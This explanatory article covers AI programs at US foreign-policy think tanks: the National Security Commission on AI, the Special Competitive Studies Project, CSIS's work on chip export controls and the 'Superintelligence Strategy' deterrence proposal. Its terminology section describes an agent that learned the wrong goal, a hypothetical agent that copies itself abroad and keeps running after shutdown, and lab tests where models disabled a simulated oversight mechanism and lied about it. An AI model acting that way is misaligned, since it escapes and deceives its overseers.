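# AI programs at foreign-policy and national-security think tanks

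## What these think tanks do and how AI reached their agenda

A think tank is an organisation outside government that researches policy and tries to inform or influence policymakers. The United States has well over a thousand. Several dozen focus on foreign policy and defence, and a handful of these regularly feature in Washington's debates about artificial intelligence (AI): the Brookings Institution, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Atlantic Council. Chatham House in London is a British counterpart. Such institutes have built AI programs since about 2018, and their analysts now advise governments on which chips to sell abroad, how far to trust AI in weapons and what to discuss with China.

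Think tanks were working on foreign policy long before they took up AI. *Think Tanks and U.S. Foreign Policy* (Haass, 2002), written while Haass directed policy planning at the State Department, sorts American think tanks into three waves. The first came in the early twentieth century, when founders wanted to give officials impartial advice. Carnegie dates from 1910 and the forerunner of Brookings from 1916. The Council on Foreign Relations followed in 1921, after a group of scholars had advised the US delegation at the Paris peace conference. Chatham House grew out of the same conference, according to a moderator at a Council on Foreign Relations event. Government money funded a second wave after 1945. RAND, which began in 1948 with Air Force funding, did early work on game theory and strategic bargaining that still shapes thinking about deterrence. A third wave, starting in the 1970s, gave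 advocacy as much weight as research.

### What they produce and who reads it

Think tanks publish books, long reports, short briefs and newspaper columns, but much of their other work happens out of public view. According to the Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*, analysts advise Congress and the executive branch on pending bills, write questions for congressional hearings, testify at those same hearings and sometimes help draft the law. Quincy is itself a think tank, with a declared aim of exposing the dangers of a militarised foreign policy. By Quincy's count, the House of Representatives called on CSIS for testimony more often than on any other think tank over two sessions of Congress.

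Brookings' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) illustrates the range of this work. One fellow met staff of the House committee that handles disaster policy, another testified on highway funding, and a team of economists built a tracker of daily Treasury payments and sent it to members of Congress. On AI, two Brookings scholars submitted recommendations for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and Brookings reports that White House memos on how agencies buy AI reflected those recommendations. Such claims are hard to check because an office receives similar advice from many sources, and an annual report is written partly for donors.

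Think tanks also use war games, commissions and Track II dialogues. In a war game, players act as governments and work through an imagined crisis move by move, so that planners can find bad decisions before they face a real crisis. A commission brings together former officials, legislators and executives, who agree on recommendations and issue them under their own names. Congress can also create commissions, which are public bodies. In a Track II dialogue, experts from two countries, often including former officials, hold unofficial talks and do not negotiate for their governments. Carnegie, for instance, hosted meetings between South African politicians, clergy and exiles over eight years from the mid-1980s, which Haass credits with helping the country's transition.

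Track II dialogues appeal to governments because they can disown the results. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in Brookings' talks with Chinese experts, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that participants can explore where two countries' policies might overlap, and governments can adopt some of the results or walk away. He says officials read think-tank work because they have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies of every question and rely on outsiders who do.

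Staffing is the other reason. Each new American president replaces hundreds of middle and senior officials, and think tanks supply many of the replacements and take in many of those who leave. A paper from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, uses the term "Human Resource Tank" for this service. The movement of people between government, think tanks and companies is commonly known as the revolving door. An official may therefore be reading a brief by a former colleague or a future boss. Haass considers the revolving door a national strength, though he had himself alternated between government posts and four think tanks. Critics see it as a conflict of interest.

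Academic careers reward contributions to theory, and a professor can spend years on a question no official has asked. Think-tank analysts instead time their work to budgets, summits and bills. Lobby groups do too, but they serve the interests of a client or their members. Think tanks claim independence from their funders, and some have rules to support that claim. Brookings, for example, bars its staff from any activity that would require registration under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, the US law on people who act for foreign interests. Even so, the distinction between think tanks and lobby groups is not always clear. The Quincy Institute says some think-tank work looks more like public relations and lobbying than research. Del Rosso (2021), in *Beyond Unhelpful Metaphors*, is more sympathetic to analysts who try to "bridge knowledge to power", and objects to calling the whole foreign-policy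 community "the blob" because the nickname caricatures what they do.

Staff at specialist AI safety organisations start with the technology and ask, for example, how to test a model for dangerous abilities or how to keep it doing what its developers intend, while foreign-policy institutes start with states and approach AI as they approach missiles or trade. The two kinds of organisation also borrow from each other. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a specialist body, examines unofficial diplomatic talks, including the danger that they reveal how advanced a country's offensive AI is. Scott Singer, a Carnegie researcher, belonged to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

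### Who pays

These think tanks get most of their money from foundations, companies, governments and individuals. *Our Donors* lists CSIS's supporters for the year to September 2025 under roughly those four categories. Gifts and grants make up more than 80% of Brookings's annual revenue, and foreign governments typically provide less than 5% of its total support. A donor list from Brookings (2026) includes the Hewlett Foundation in the bracket from $1 million to just under $2 million, and Amazon and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, in the next bracket down, which starts at $500,000.

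Government money is more prominent at other think tanks. CSIS lists the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in the top bracket, $250,000 and up, of its *U.S. and Allied/Partner Government* donors. Chatham House draws on membership as well as grants, and its largest institutional funders include the British and Canadian foreign ministries. RAND differs from the others because it works directly for the US government. The Quincy Institute found that the government gave leading think tanks at least $1.49 billion between 2019 and 2023, and that $1.4 billion of it went to RAND.

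The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) has the most recent figures for the sector as a whole. Foreign governments gave over $25 million and Pentagon contractors $7 million to 75 foreign-policy think tanks in 2024. Both totals are too low, because about 40% of the institutes name no donors. They also leave out foundations, individuals and most technology companies, and private donors fund several of the AI programs. The software entrepreneur Romesh Wadhwani made the AI center at CSIS (2023) possible with a $5 million commitment. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, funded the AI safety project at CNAS (2022). The Minderoo Foundation and the Berggruen Institute paid for the talks described in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The Berggruen Institute is itself a think tank, and the Quincy Institute names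 only one donor to it, the Nicolas Berggruen Charitable Trust.

### The terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Building one takes a lot of *compute*, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Chips are physical goods made by a few companies, so governments can count and stop them more easily than software or ideas. This is why *export controls*, government rules that limit which technology may go abroad, have become the main tool of American policy on China's AI.

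*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of tasks, but definitions differ between institutes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it more strictly, as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Analysts who disagree about when AGI will arrive may only be using different definitions.

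*Misuse* is when people deliberately use AI to cause harm. For example, someone without laboratory training might ask a chatbot how to grow and spread a dangerous virus. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

*Misalignment* occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, which can cause harm that nobody intended. Researchers once trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that spot rather than to collect the coin, and its trainers could not have noticed while the coin stayed there.

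*Loss of control* occurs when an AI system acts outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. For example, a company's AI agent might copy itself to servers abroad, hide the copies and keep working after the company shuts down the original. Bengio and colleagues argue that loss of control would require the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives the system the opportunity. They cite laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. The experimenters remained in control throughout, so the tests provide evidence about the first two conditions but not the third. Experts disagree widely on how likely loss of control is.

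People often confuse these three ideas because they overlap. A person could instruct a system to escape control, which would be both misuse and loss of control. A chatbot that threatens its users is misaligned, but its maker can still switch it off. *Passive* loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer make decisions without it, can happen even if the AI never resists them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further, arguing that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. This correction is useful to a defence ministry because it draws attention to ordinary dependence on software.

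Two further terms describe the size of a disaster, whatever its cause. In CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers rank crises by how well states can respond. A *catastrophic risk* is the risk of an event that at first exceeds what a state can manage and causes large losses of life or economic vitality. An example would be a national financial meltdown set off by AI trading programs. An *existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation. An example would be an AI system that permanently escapes control and causes extinction, which some experts consider plausible and others dismiss.

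### How AI came in

AI reached the think tanks' agenda through the annual act that sets US defence policy, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018 and which created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) names Elise Stefanik, a Republican who chaired a House defence subcommittee, as the key lawmaker behind the provision. The trade publication Inside Defense reported that executives of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle would sit on the commission with former security officials and academics, as US officials increasingly worried that China would overtake the United States. In 2021, after the commission delivered its final report, its chair, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, launched a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project. By then Brookings had been talking to Chinese experts for two years, in partnership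 with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 August 2018 | US law creates the National Security Commission on AI |
| 23 October 2019 | Brookings and CISS hold the first round of their dialogue, in Beijing |
| 5 October 2021 | Schmidt announces the Special Competitive Studies Project |
| 17 August 2022 | CNAS starts its project on AI safety and stability |
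| 3 April 2023 | CSIS opens the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies |
| 2025–26 | The Atlantic Council runs a commission on AI |

Four of the six entries come before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and the wider public took notice. The early programs took shape when most officials saw AI as a component of military and intelligence systems, and military AI was the first of three recurring subjects. The 2018 act also required the Secretary of Defense to draw up a strategic plan for AI, as CNAS's *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone in AI* (2018) noted within weeks, so the Pentagon needed advice. Four years later, CNAS justified its own project with an argument familiar in defence studies: AI systems fail in unexpected ways, and armed forces react to each other, so one country's hasty adoption can endanger both sides.

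Competition with China reached the agenda along with AI. *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) describes the congressional commission as an effort from the start to secure American leadership in a contest with presumed adversaries. Inside Defense observed that most of the AI findings and recommendations in the commission's final report were framed around that contest. CSIS used similar language when it opened its center, describing the United States and China as leading a new phase of global competition.

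International governance, the third subject, reached the agenda through diplomacy. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired Marine general who then led Brookings, helped run the first rounds of the Brookings-Tsinghua talks. In *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, Fu and Allen (2020) wrote that the talks covered AI-enabled military systems, and they urged both countries to develop common norms despite worsening relations. The two institutes had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). In May 2026, the two countries' leaders agreed to open an official dialogue on AI.

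These were the natural starting points for institutes that already employed retired officers, former arms-control negotiators and China specialists, and had readers in the Pentagon and the State Department. They could apply methods from the nuclear age with little change, though those methods fit AI imperfectly. Edelman heard calls for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency at the UN conference in Geneva where he spoke in 2026. He replied on Brookings' podcast that no state has a monopoly to bargain with, because private companies invented AI with help from academia.

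A second difficulty is that arms control and great-power rivalry both concern what governments do with a technology. A model that acts against its developer's wishes has no government behind it to deter or negotiate with, so analysts trained to study states could easily treat the problem as outside their field. CNAS was an early partial exception. Its 2022 project listed preventing catastrophic AI failures first among its lines of work, ahead of improving safety procedures at the Defense Department and governing compute.

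## The National Security Commission on AI and the Special Competitive Studies Project

Congress asked the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) how the United States could advance AI and related technologies to meet its security and defence needs. Politicians of both parties chose the fifteen members. Six congressional committees chose two each, and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the other three, according to NSCAI's list of commissioners. Mac Thornberry, a Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, nominated Eric Schmidt, who became chair. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, nominated the vice chair, Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense.

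The technology executives among them were Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. Gilman Louie was a venture capitalist, and others came from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Georgetown University and Dakota State University. They approved their final report unanimously and sent it to Congress and the president on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

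### What the commission recommended

NSCAI's 756-page *Final Report* opens with *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, in which Schmidt and Work warn that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." Most of the remedies in the executive summary involve more money, more technical staff or a stronger role for the White House.

The commissioners wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. For the armed forces, they explained in NSCAI's *AI and Warfare*, this meant troops with basic digital skills and access to the software and infrastructure they needed. They argued that people cannot react fast enough to drone swarms, missiles or cyberattacks directed by AI, so a military that defends itself without AI will lose.

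The speed of such weapons also makes them dangerous, because a crisis can escalate before anyone has decided that it should. The commissioners accepted this and advised the United States to affirm publicly that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, to seek the same commitment from Russia and China, and to discuss crisis stability with its competitors. But they would not support a global ban on autonomous weapons, arguing that properly designed and tested weapons can comply with the laws of war if a human commander authorises their use. Klare pointed out that many people in the human rights and arms control community doubt that fully autonomous weapons can be trusted to do so.

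The commissioners thought the government's worst AI problem was its shortage of technical staff. They proposed a Digital Service Academy to train government technologists, a civilian reserve of part-time experts, and a Digital Corps modelled on the Army Medical Corps. They also wanted to make immigration easier for skilled workers.

Schmidt and Work argued for reviving American chip production mainly because one plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. They estimated this would cost perhaps $35 billion. Their goal was for the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China, with several domestic sources of supply and export controls on chipmaking equipment coordinated with allies.

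The commissioners wanted non-defence spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. They also wanted a national pool of computing power and data for researchers, and a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, led by the vice president. They believed China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and Schmidt and Work wrote that America "must win" the part of the AI competition that intensifies its strategic rivalry with China.

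### The commissioners' own interests

Several commissioners stood to gain from this advice. The research pool would include cloud computing, which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell. A Pentagon that built common digital infrastructure and bought AI faster would be a better customer for them. A venture capitalist could expect AI start-ups to rise in value as federal funding increased. The objection applies especially to Schmidt, because he made his fortune at Google and led the commission.

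The commission's defenders can reply that Congress wanted people who knew the industry. Schmidt and Work presented the executives' experience as an asset, writing that the business leaders were the most frustrated by slow progress in government because they had seen large institutions adopt AI. The academics and former officials on the commission voted for the same text. Some of the advice also went against the interests of the largest companies. Schmidt and Work worried that only "a few big companies and powerful states" could afford major breakthroughs, and the research pool was meant to give others a chance to make them.

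That last point is weaker than it looks, because a cloud provider can profit from supplying its smaller rivals. The clear overlap of interests makes the commission's unanimity weak evidence for its spending proposals, since no member had an obvious reason to argue for less. It does not show that any recommendation was wrong or that a commission without executives would have decided otherwise.

### General AI and safety

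The commissioners paid little attention to artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a chapter of NSCAI's final report, says that AI had so far shown "narrow and deep competencies" that differed fundamentally from human abilities. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) explains their thinking more clearly, noting that researchers disagreed about whether AGI needed specific breakthroughs or would come from steady progress across many skills. The commissioners expected AGI to have an enormous effect on the economy, society and security if anyone achieved it, and thought the United States should work towards it. But they judged that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed".

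The same chapter contains a reason to doubt that forecast. The commissioners observed that five years earlier few people would have predicted systems that could write text almost indistinguishable from a person's. The executive summary does not mention general AI or loss of control.

NSCAI's chapter on safety, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, is about reliability. The commissioners described AI systems as prone to fail at the edges of their competence, vulnerable to attack and hard to test with existing methods. They asked for more research on robustness, new kinds of testing, and standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. They also recommended that systems check their own inputs and limit the damage when a component fails, and that every agency critical to national security have a full-time senior official responsible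 for these matters.

Much of this would also help with a misaligned system. The commissioners wanted research that would let users see whether a system was operating as intended, and they wanted agencies to monitor systems in use. But their stated motive was adoption. They argued that leaders would not buy unreliable AI and operators would not use it. This argument applies to a targeting system that misidentifies a truck, but not to a system that pursues the wrong goal yet works well enough that everyone wants it.

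In a joint comment with two research organisations, the Future of Life Institute (2020), which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, had urged the commission to balance the pursuit of military advantage against the risks of arms races, accidents, unintended escalation and misuse. The commission's advice on nuclear weapons and crisis talks partly addresses these risks, but its report as a whole still treats falling behind China as the greater danger.

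### What became law

Ylli Bajraktari, who had been the commission's executive director, told a Senate forum on AI in 2023 that Congress had passed "many of our legislative recommendations into law". His submission, *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*, does not list them, and the recommendations that can be traced have mixed histories.

Chips look like the biggest success. In August 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $39 billion in grants and loans for chip manufacturing and a 25% tax credit for investment, according to *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025) from ITIF, a technology-policy think tank. ITIF credits the law with helping to attract $540 billion of investment. President Trump signed an increase in the credit to 35% on 4 July 2025, according to an update to ITIF's *Extend the Semiconductor Sector Investment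 Credit* (2024).

The sum is close to the $35 billion that Schmidt and Work had suggested. But members of the previous Congress had included a chip tax credit in a bill, the *CHIPS for America Act*, before the commission finished its work. The commission had also published interim reports by then, so the commission and Congress could each have influenced the other. It is safe to say only that the final report added weight to a campaign already under way in Congress.

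By contrast, Federal News Network's *Tech panel pushes ‘new public-private model’ for competition with China* traces the idea for a Technology Competitiveness Council directly to the commission's final report. The House had a proposal to create the council by 2022, but Bajraktari was still asking senators for it a year later, more than two years after the commission reported. He also asked them for the $32 billion in research spending that the commission had recommended and for the research pool, by then known as the National AI Research Resource.

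### From commission to think tank

The commission's mandate ended in October 2021, and its staff continued their work almost immediately at the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). Miller (2021) reported in *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* that Schmidt, who chaired both bodies, had committed his own money to SCSP. Congress had created the commission for a fixed period, but SCSP was private and had no closing date set by law.

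NSCAI's *Staff List* names five executives: Bajraktari and the commission's chief of staff, director of operations, general counsel and head of communications. All five still held senior posts at SCSP in late 2025. Bajraktari was its chief executive and Schmidt its chair. Of the 23 staff then on SCSP's team page, 14 had worked for the commission. Work and Thornberry sat on the board of advisors; Thornberry had nominated Schmidt to the commission.

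SCSP's founders modelled it on a Cold War programme, the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 to examine the main problems facing the United States. Henry Kissinger, then a young academic, led the project, and Bajraktari says Kissinger urged them to repeat it. SCSP credits the original with shaping Eisenhower's policies and both parties' presidential campaigns in 1960, and hopes for similar influence. SCSP's panels cover foreign policy, intelligence, defence, the economy, society and future technology.

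In its first report, published in 2022, SCSP argued that the years from 2025 to 2030 would decide the contest with China, so the government had to organise at once. It recommended that the government set "moonshots", large national goals for technology, to rally private companies. SCSP was cautious about regulation and preferred strengthening existing agencies to creating new ones. Bajraktari told the Senate forum that regulators should concentrate on uses of AI with large consequences for society, though he said a central authority might eventually be needed.

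SCSP has since expanded well beyond AI. By October 2026 it was running commissions on robotics and on quantum technology, and the robotics commission had just released ten preliminary findings on advanced manufacturing. Its other 2026 publications include a study of AI's effect on Army jobs, a survey with the polling company Gallup on American attitudes to AI, and *The Open Frontier*, on how the United States can win the race to spread AI. Bajraktari was presenting a live briefing twice a week. According to its website, SCSP's aim was still to win the competition with China by 2030.

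### The AGI memo

In January 2025, SCSP addressed a six-page memo on AGI to Trump as he returned to office. Four years earlier, the commission's staff had helped draft a report that put general AI decades away. In *Memos to the President*, several of the same people expected "the next level of AGI" within the year. They based this on a blog post by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and an article by Bajraktari himself, which are weak support for a national program.

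The memo begins by comparing the two countries. SCSP judged that the United States led in frontier models, chips and private investment, which in 2023 was almost nine times China's. China generated about twice as much electricity and, in SCSP's view, was better organised. Two institutes in Beijing were openly pursuing AGI with national backing, while Washington had no named AGI program and relied on small pilots.

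SCSP proposed a set of parallel moonshots, which it also called "Manhattan-styled programs" after the wartime project that built the atomic bomb. The most concrete was a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington. A general would lead it and the president's AI adviser would oversee it, an arrangement modeled on Operation Warp Speed, the government's Covid vaccine program. A White House committee would spend six months getting the programs started. A small team of strategists would report to the vice president's office, much as the Technology Competitiveness Council would have.

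The memo contains no budget. SCSP argued that several moonshots were affordable because AGI "is not a pure hardware game". But it had just compared the two countries by their chips, data centres and power supply, and it went on to propose a national infrastructure bank to finance AGI projects. If hardware matters that much, several simultaneous programs would either compete for the same chips or cost a great deal.

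In the last part of the memo, SCSP wanted the National Security Council to prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that other countries had turned into weapons against the United States. At home it proposed export controls, stronger cybersecurity, protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a clear position on open-source models that rivals could weaponise. It also recommended international cooperation on AGI security, including joint research and common standards.

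All of these measures protect AGI from thieves and enemies, or protect the United States from other people's AGI. SCSP proposed no test for a moonshot to pass before going ahead, and did not discuss what to do if an American system escaped control. The phrase "safe and controllable" AGI appears in the memo only in a description of the goals of one of the Beijing institutes. The omission is odd because SCSP's own *Vision for Competitiveness*, published in May 2024, had recommended investment in reducing misalignment. SCSP also left out an argument that would have helped its case. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that keeping very powerful AI safe and secure may be beyond private companies, and cites a RAND finding that, without government help, they may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights.

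### Schmidt's case against a Manhattan Project

Two months later, Schmidt, SCSP's chair, took a very different position in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The paper opposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which it defined as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplied data to AI developers.

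They named the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission as their target. The commission advises Congress and had called in 2024 for a Manhattan-style program to reach AGI first. When Axios asked one of its members, Michael Kuiken, about the danger of losing control, he replied that he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese. He accepted that there were risks along the way, but he did not address whether any government could control AGI.

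Hendrycks and his co-authors addressed both problems by considering how China would view a giant American project. They argued that satellites would spot the site and that many of the best researchers would be Chinese nationals. If the project succeeded, the United States could dictate terms to everyone else. If it failed and the system escaped control, China and the rest of the world would suffer. China would therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it was finished.

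They also thought loss of control was likely in such a race. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year, and people could not properly check each generation before it built the next. They called losing control "highly likely and the default" if anyone ran this process at full speed with existing safeguards. They noted that Arthur Compton, a senior Manhattan Project physicist, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They feared that officials worried about losing to a rival might accept a greater than one-in-ten chance of losing control.

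"Superintelligence Strategy" proposed deterrence instead of a race, under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each power would know that a bid for AI dominance would provoke sabotage, beginning with covert operations and cyberattacks and escalating, if necessary, to strikes on data centres. To keep this stable, governments would make clear in advance what would trigger each response, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see enough of their projects to avoid panic. Controls on chips would keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and domestic chip production would keep the country competitive.

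The two documents are partly compatible. SCSP wanted several programs serving national security, and did not explicitly call for one project to build superintelligence. Both documents favour chip controls, secure model weights and plans to disable hostile AI. But SCSP also promised American "dominance for the next century", the kind of ambition Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected rivals to attack. SCSP treated sabotage as an option for the American president, while the three authors assumed that China's leaders would have it too, and a cluster on a military base near Washington would be an obvious target.

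MAIM works only while rivals can disrupt a project by limited means. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which also opposes a race, points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest only on the threat of missile strikes and would be dangerously unstable. SCSP's memo asks the government to require cybersecurity standards that protect AGI projects from sabotage, which would move deterrence toward that instability.

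## The Center for Strategic and International Studies and its Wadhwani AI Center

CSIS was already a large think tank when it took up AI as a separate subject. In April 2023 it opened the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies, now called the Wadhwani AI Center. The center's founding donor, Romesh Wadhwani, committed $5 million and is also a CSIS trustee.

CSIS tasked the center with helping officials understand fast-moving technologies and their effects on national security. At the launch event, which the trade publication MeriTalk covered, Wadhwani said China was ahead of the United States in using AI and that American strategy and regulation could not keep up with the technology. Gregory Allen, the center's first director, wanted the government to understand AI, promote its use, and protect the country from accidents and deliberate misuse.

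Allen had joined CSIS in 2022 from the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, where he was director of strategy and policy. CSIS (2025) announced the appointment of his successor, Aalok Mehta, on 4 November 2025. Mehta had led policy on responsible AI at Google, advised the nonprofit SeedAI, and run domestic policy at OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT. Before that he worked at the White House, the Federal Communications Commission and the House of Representatives. Allen stayed on as a senior adviser for a time, then announced on the center's podcast that he was leaving CSIS (CSIS, *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*).

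The agenda widened under Mehta to include data centers, jobs and AI literacy, though competition with China still frames much of it. CSIS's *Aalok Mehta* page lists podcast episodes from October 2026 on local opposition to data centers, a series of AI-related cyber incidents and a safety bill drafted by Anthropic.

### The case for the first chip controls

Export controls on chips became the center's main subject, though Allen's best-known work on them predates the center. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced sweeping limits on what China could buy. Allen explained and largely defended them that month in CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*.

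In September the government had told Nvidia and AMD to stop selling their best AI chips to China. Allen began with a common criticism of the ban, which was that Chinese chip designers had failed to compete because they had too few customers, and the ban would hand them Nvidia's. He thought this reasoning was sound for a ban on sales alone, which he considered an incomplete policy. Nvidia had about 95% of AI chip sales in China by one estimate, and its CUDA software made it hard for customers to leave. A ban on sales alone would give those customers a reason to build an alternative together.

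In Allen's view the October rules solved this problem by blocking each step China might take next:

- **Buying chips.** Sellers needed a licence for any chip that could perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS would normally refuse. The second condition singled out chips built to work together in data centers and spared those in game consoles.
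- **Designing chips.** Three companies with most of their staff in the United States dominated chip-design software. BIS also barred factories anywhere in the world from making advanced AI chips for Chinese designers. It did so through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods that foreign companies make with American technology.
- **Making chips.** China could not buy American equipment for producing processors at about 16 nanometers or below (smaller is more advanced), or for the more advanced kinds of memory chip. Such equipment needs constant attention from the supplier's engineers, so machines already in China would suffer too.
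- **Building the equipment.** BIS restricted the American components that a Chinese equipment industry would need.

Allen relied heavily on two precedents. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centers, but shell companies kept buying the chips, and a Chinese military university kept using them to build world-class supercomputers. Allen concluded that Washington could not supply China's companies without also supplying its military. The other precedent, Huawei, suggested that the method could work. Its chip-design subsidiary had left the market for several years after the United States imposed similar restrictions on it.

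He described the new policy as "strangling with an intent to kill" and expected it to devastate China's makers of advanced chips. He mainly criticized the government for being too slow to blacklist Chinese companies such as the chip designer Cambricon. He also noted that China had been stockpiling equipment, and that the consequences were not yet clear.

### How well the case has held up

Within a year Huawei was selling a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made by SMIC, the company whose older 14-nanometer line Allen thought the rules were meant to close. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes two further misjudgments in the 2022 rule. Developers could still train large models, though less efficiently, by using more of the weaker chips. Manufacturers could get around the limit on connection speed by understating their chips' speeds or selling chips with adjustable speeds.

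Four of Allen's former colleagues at CSIS, Kate Koren, Scott Kennedy, Philip Luck and Ilaria Mazzocco, raised a more serious objection. In CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, published in 2026, they argued that the controls had driven China to replace American technology much faster. Beijing had wanted self-sufficiency for years, but many Chinese companies and researchers had been less committed to it until the controls gave them a reason to join in. When Washington cut off chip-design software for a few weeks in 2025, Beijing moved money to local software companies, and its sense of urgency outlasted the ban. If this is right, each of Allen's four barriers weakens over time.

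In *Back & Forth 5*, Navin Girishankar, who heads the CSIS department that includes the AI center, and Matt Borman had already defended the controls against a similar criticism from the finance scholar Macchiavelli. They pointed out that China's drive for self-sufficiency predated the controls, so its progress should be compared with how fast it would have advanced without them. Chinese AI developers were paying double the market price for smuggled chips, and Chinese-made chips still lagged behind the best.

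They were right about the comparison, but their evidence covers only half of it. High prices show that the controls cost Chinese developers something now, but not how much faster a Chinese chip industry is growing as a result. Macchiavelli acknowledged that there was little or no empirical evidence on that. The short-term case is therefore stronger than the long-term one, though it still depends on enforcement. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, wrote that American chips had helped Chinese developers in their efforts to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

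### From the 2023 update to remote access

BIS revised the rules repeatedly. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reviewed the October 2023 update and pointed out a gap that let the Chinese company iFlyTek rent time on banned Nvidia chips through cloud providers. From November 2023, Chinese-owned companies outside China also needed a licence to receive advanced chips, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits*, but renting remained possible.

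In December 2024 BIS blacklisted 140 more companies and organisations, and offered exemptions to countries such as Japan and the Netherlands if they adopted matching controls. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* judged these steps broadly consistent with the 2022 strategy. A month later, the AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers. Those in the middle tier faced a cap of roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

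In April 2025 the Trump administration announced a ban on sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, and in July it allowed them in return for 15% of the revenue, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*. In December Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. Under a rule in force from 15 January 2026, BIS began considering such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. Exporters had to have the chips tested in the United States and could ship to China no more than half as many as they sold to American users.

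CSIS authors who disagree about the export controls still agree that Washington should not trade them away. Girishankar and Borman called the H20 reversal worrying because it made a security measure look negotiable. They wanted clear goals, closer coordination with allies, and more staff and expertise for BIS. Koren and her co-authors argued that allies would hesitate to adopt controls that Washington might drop for a trade concession. They proposed replacing the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main multilateral body, with small groups of like-minded countries. Wassenaar takes three years on average to change a control, and Russia has a veto. Koren and her co-authors also wanted Washington and Beijing to negotiate limits on how each uses export controls.

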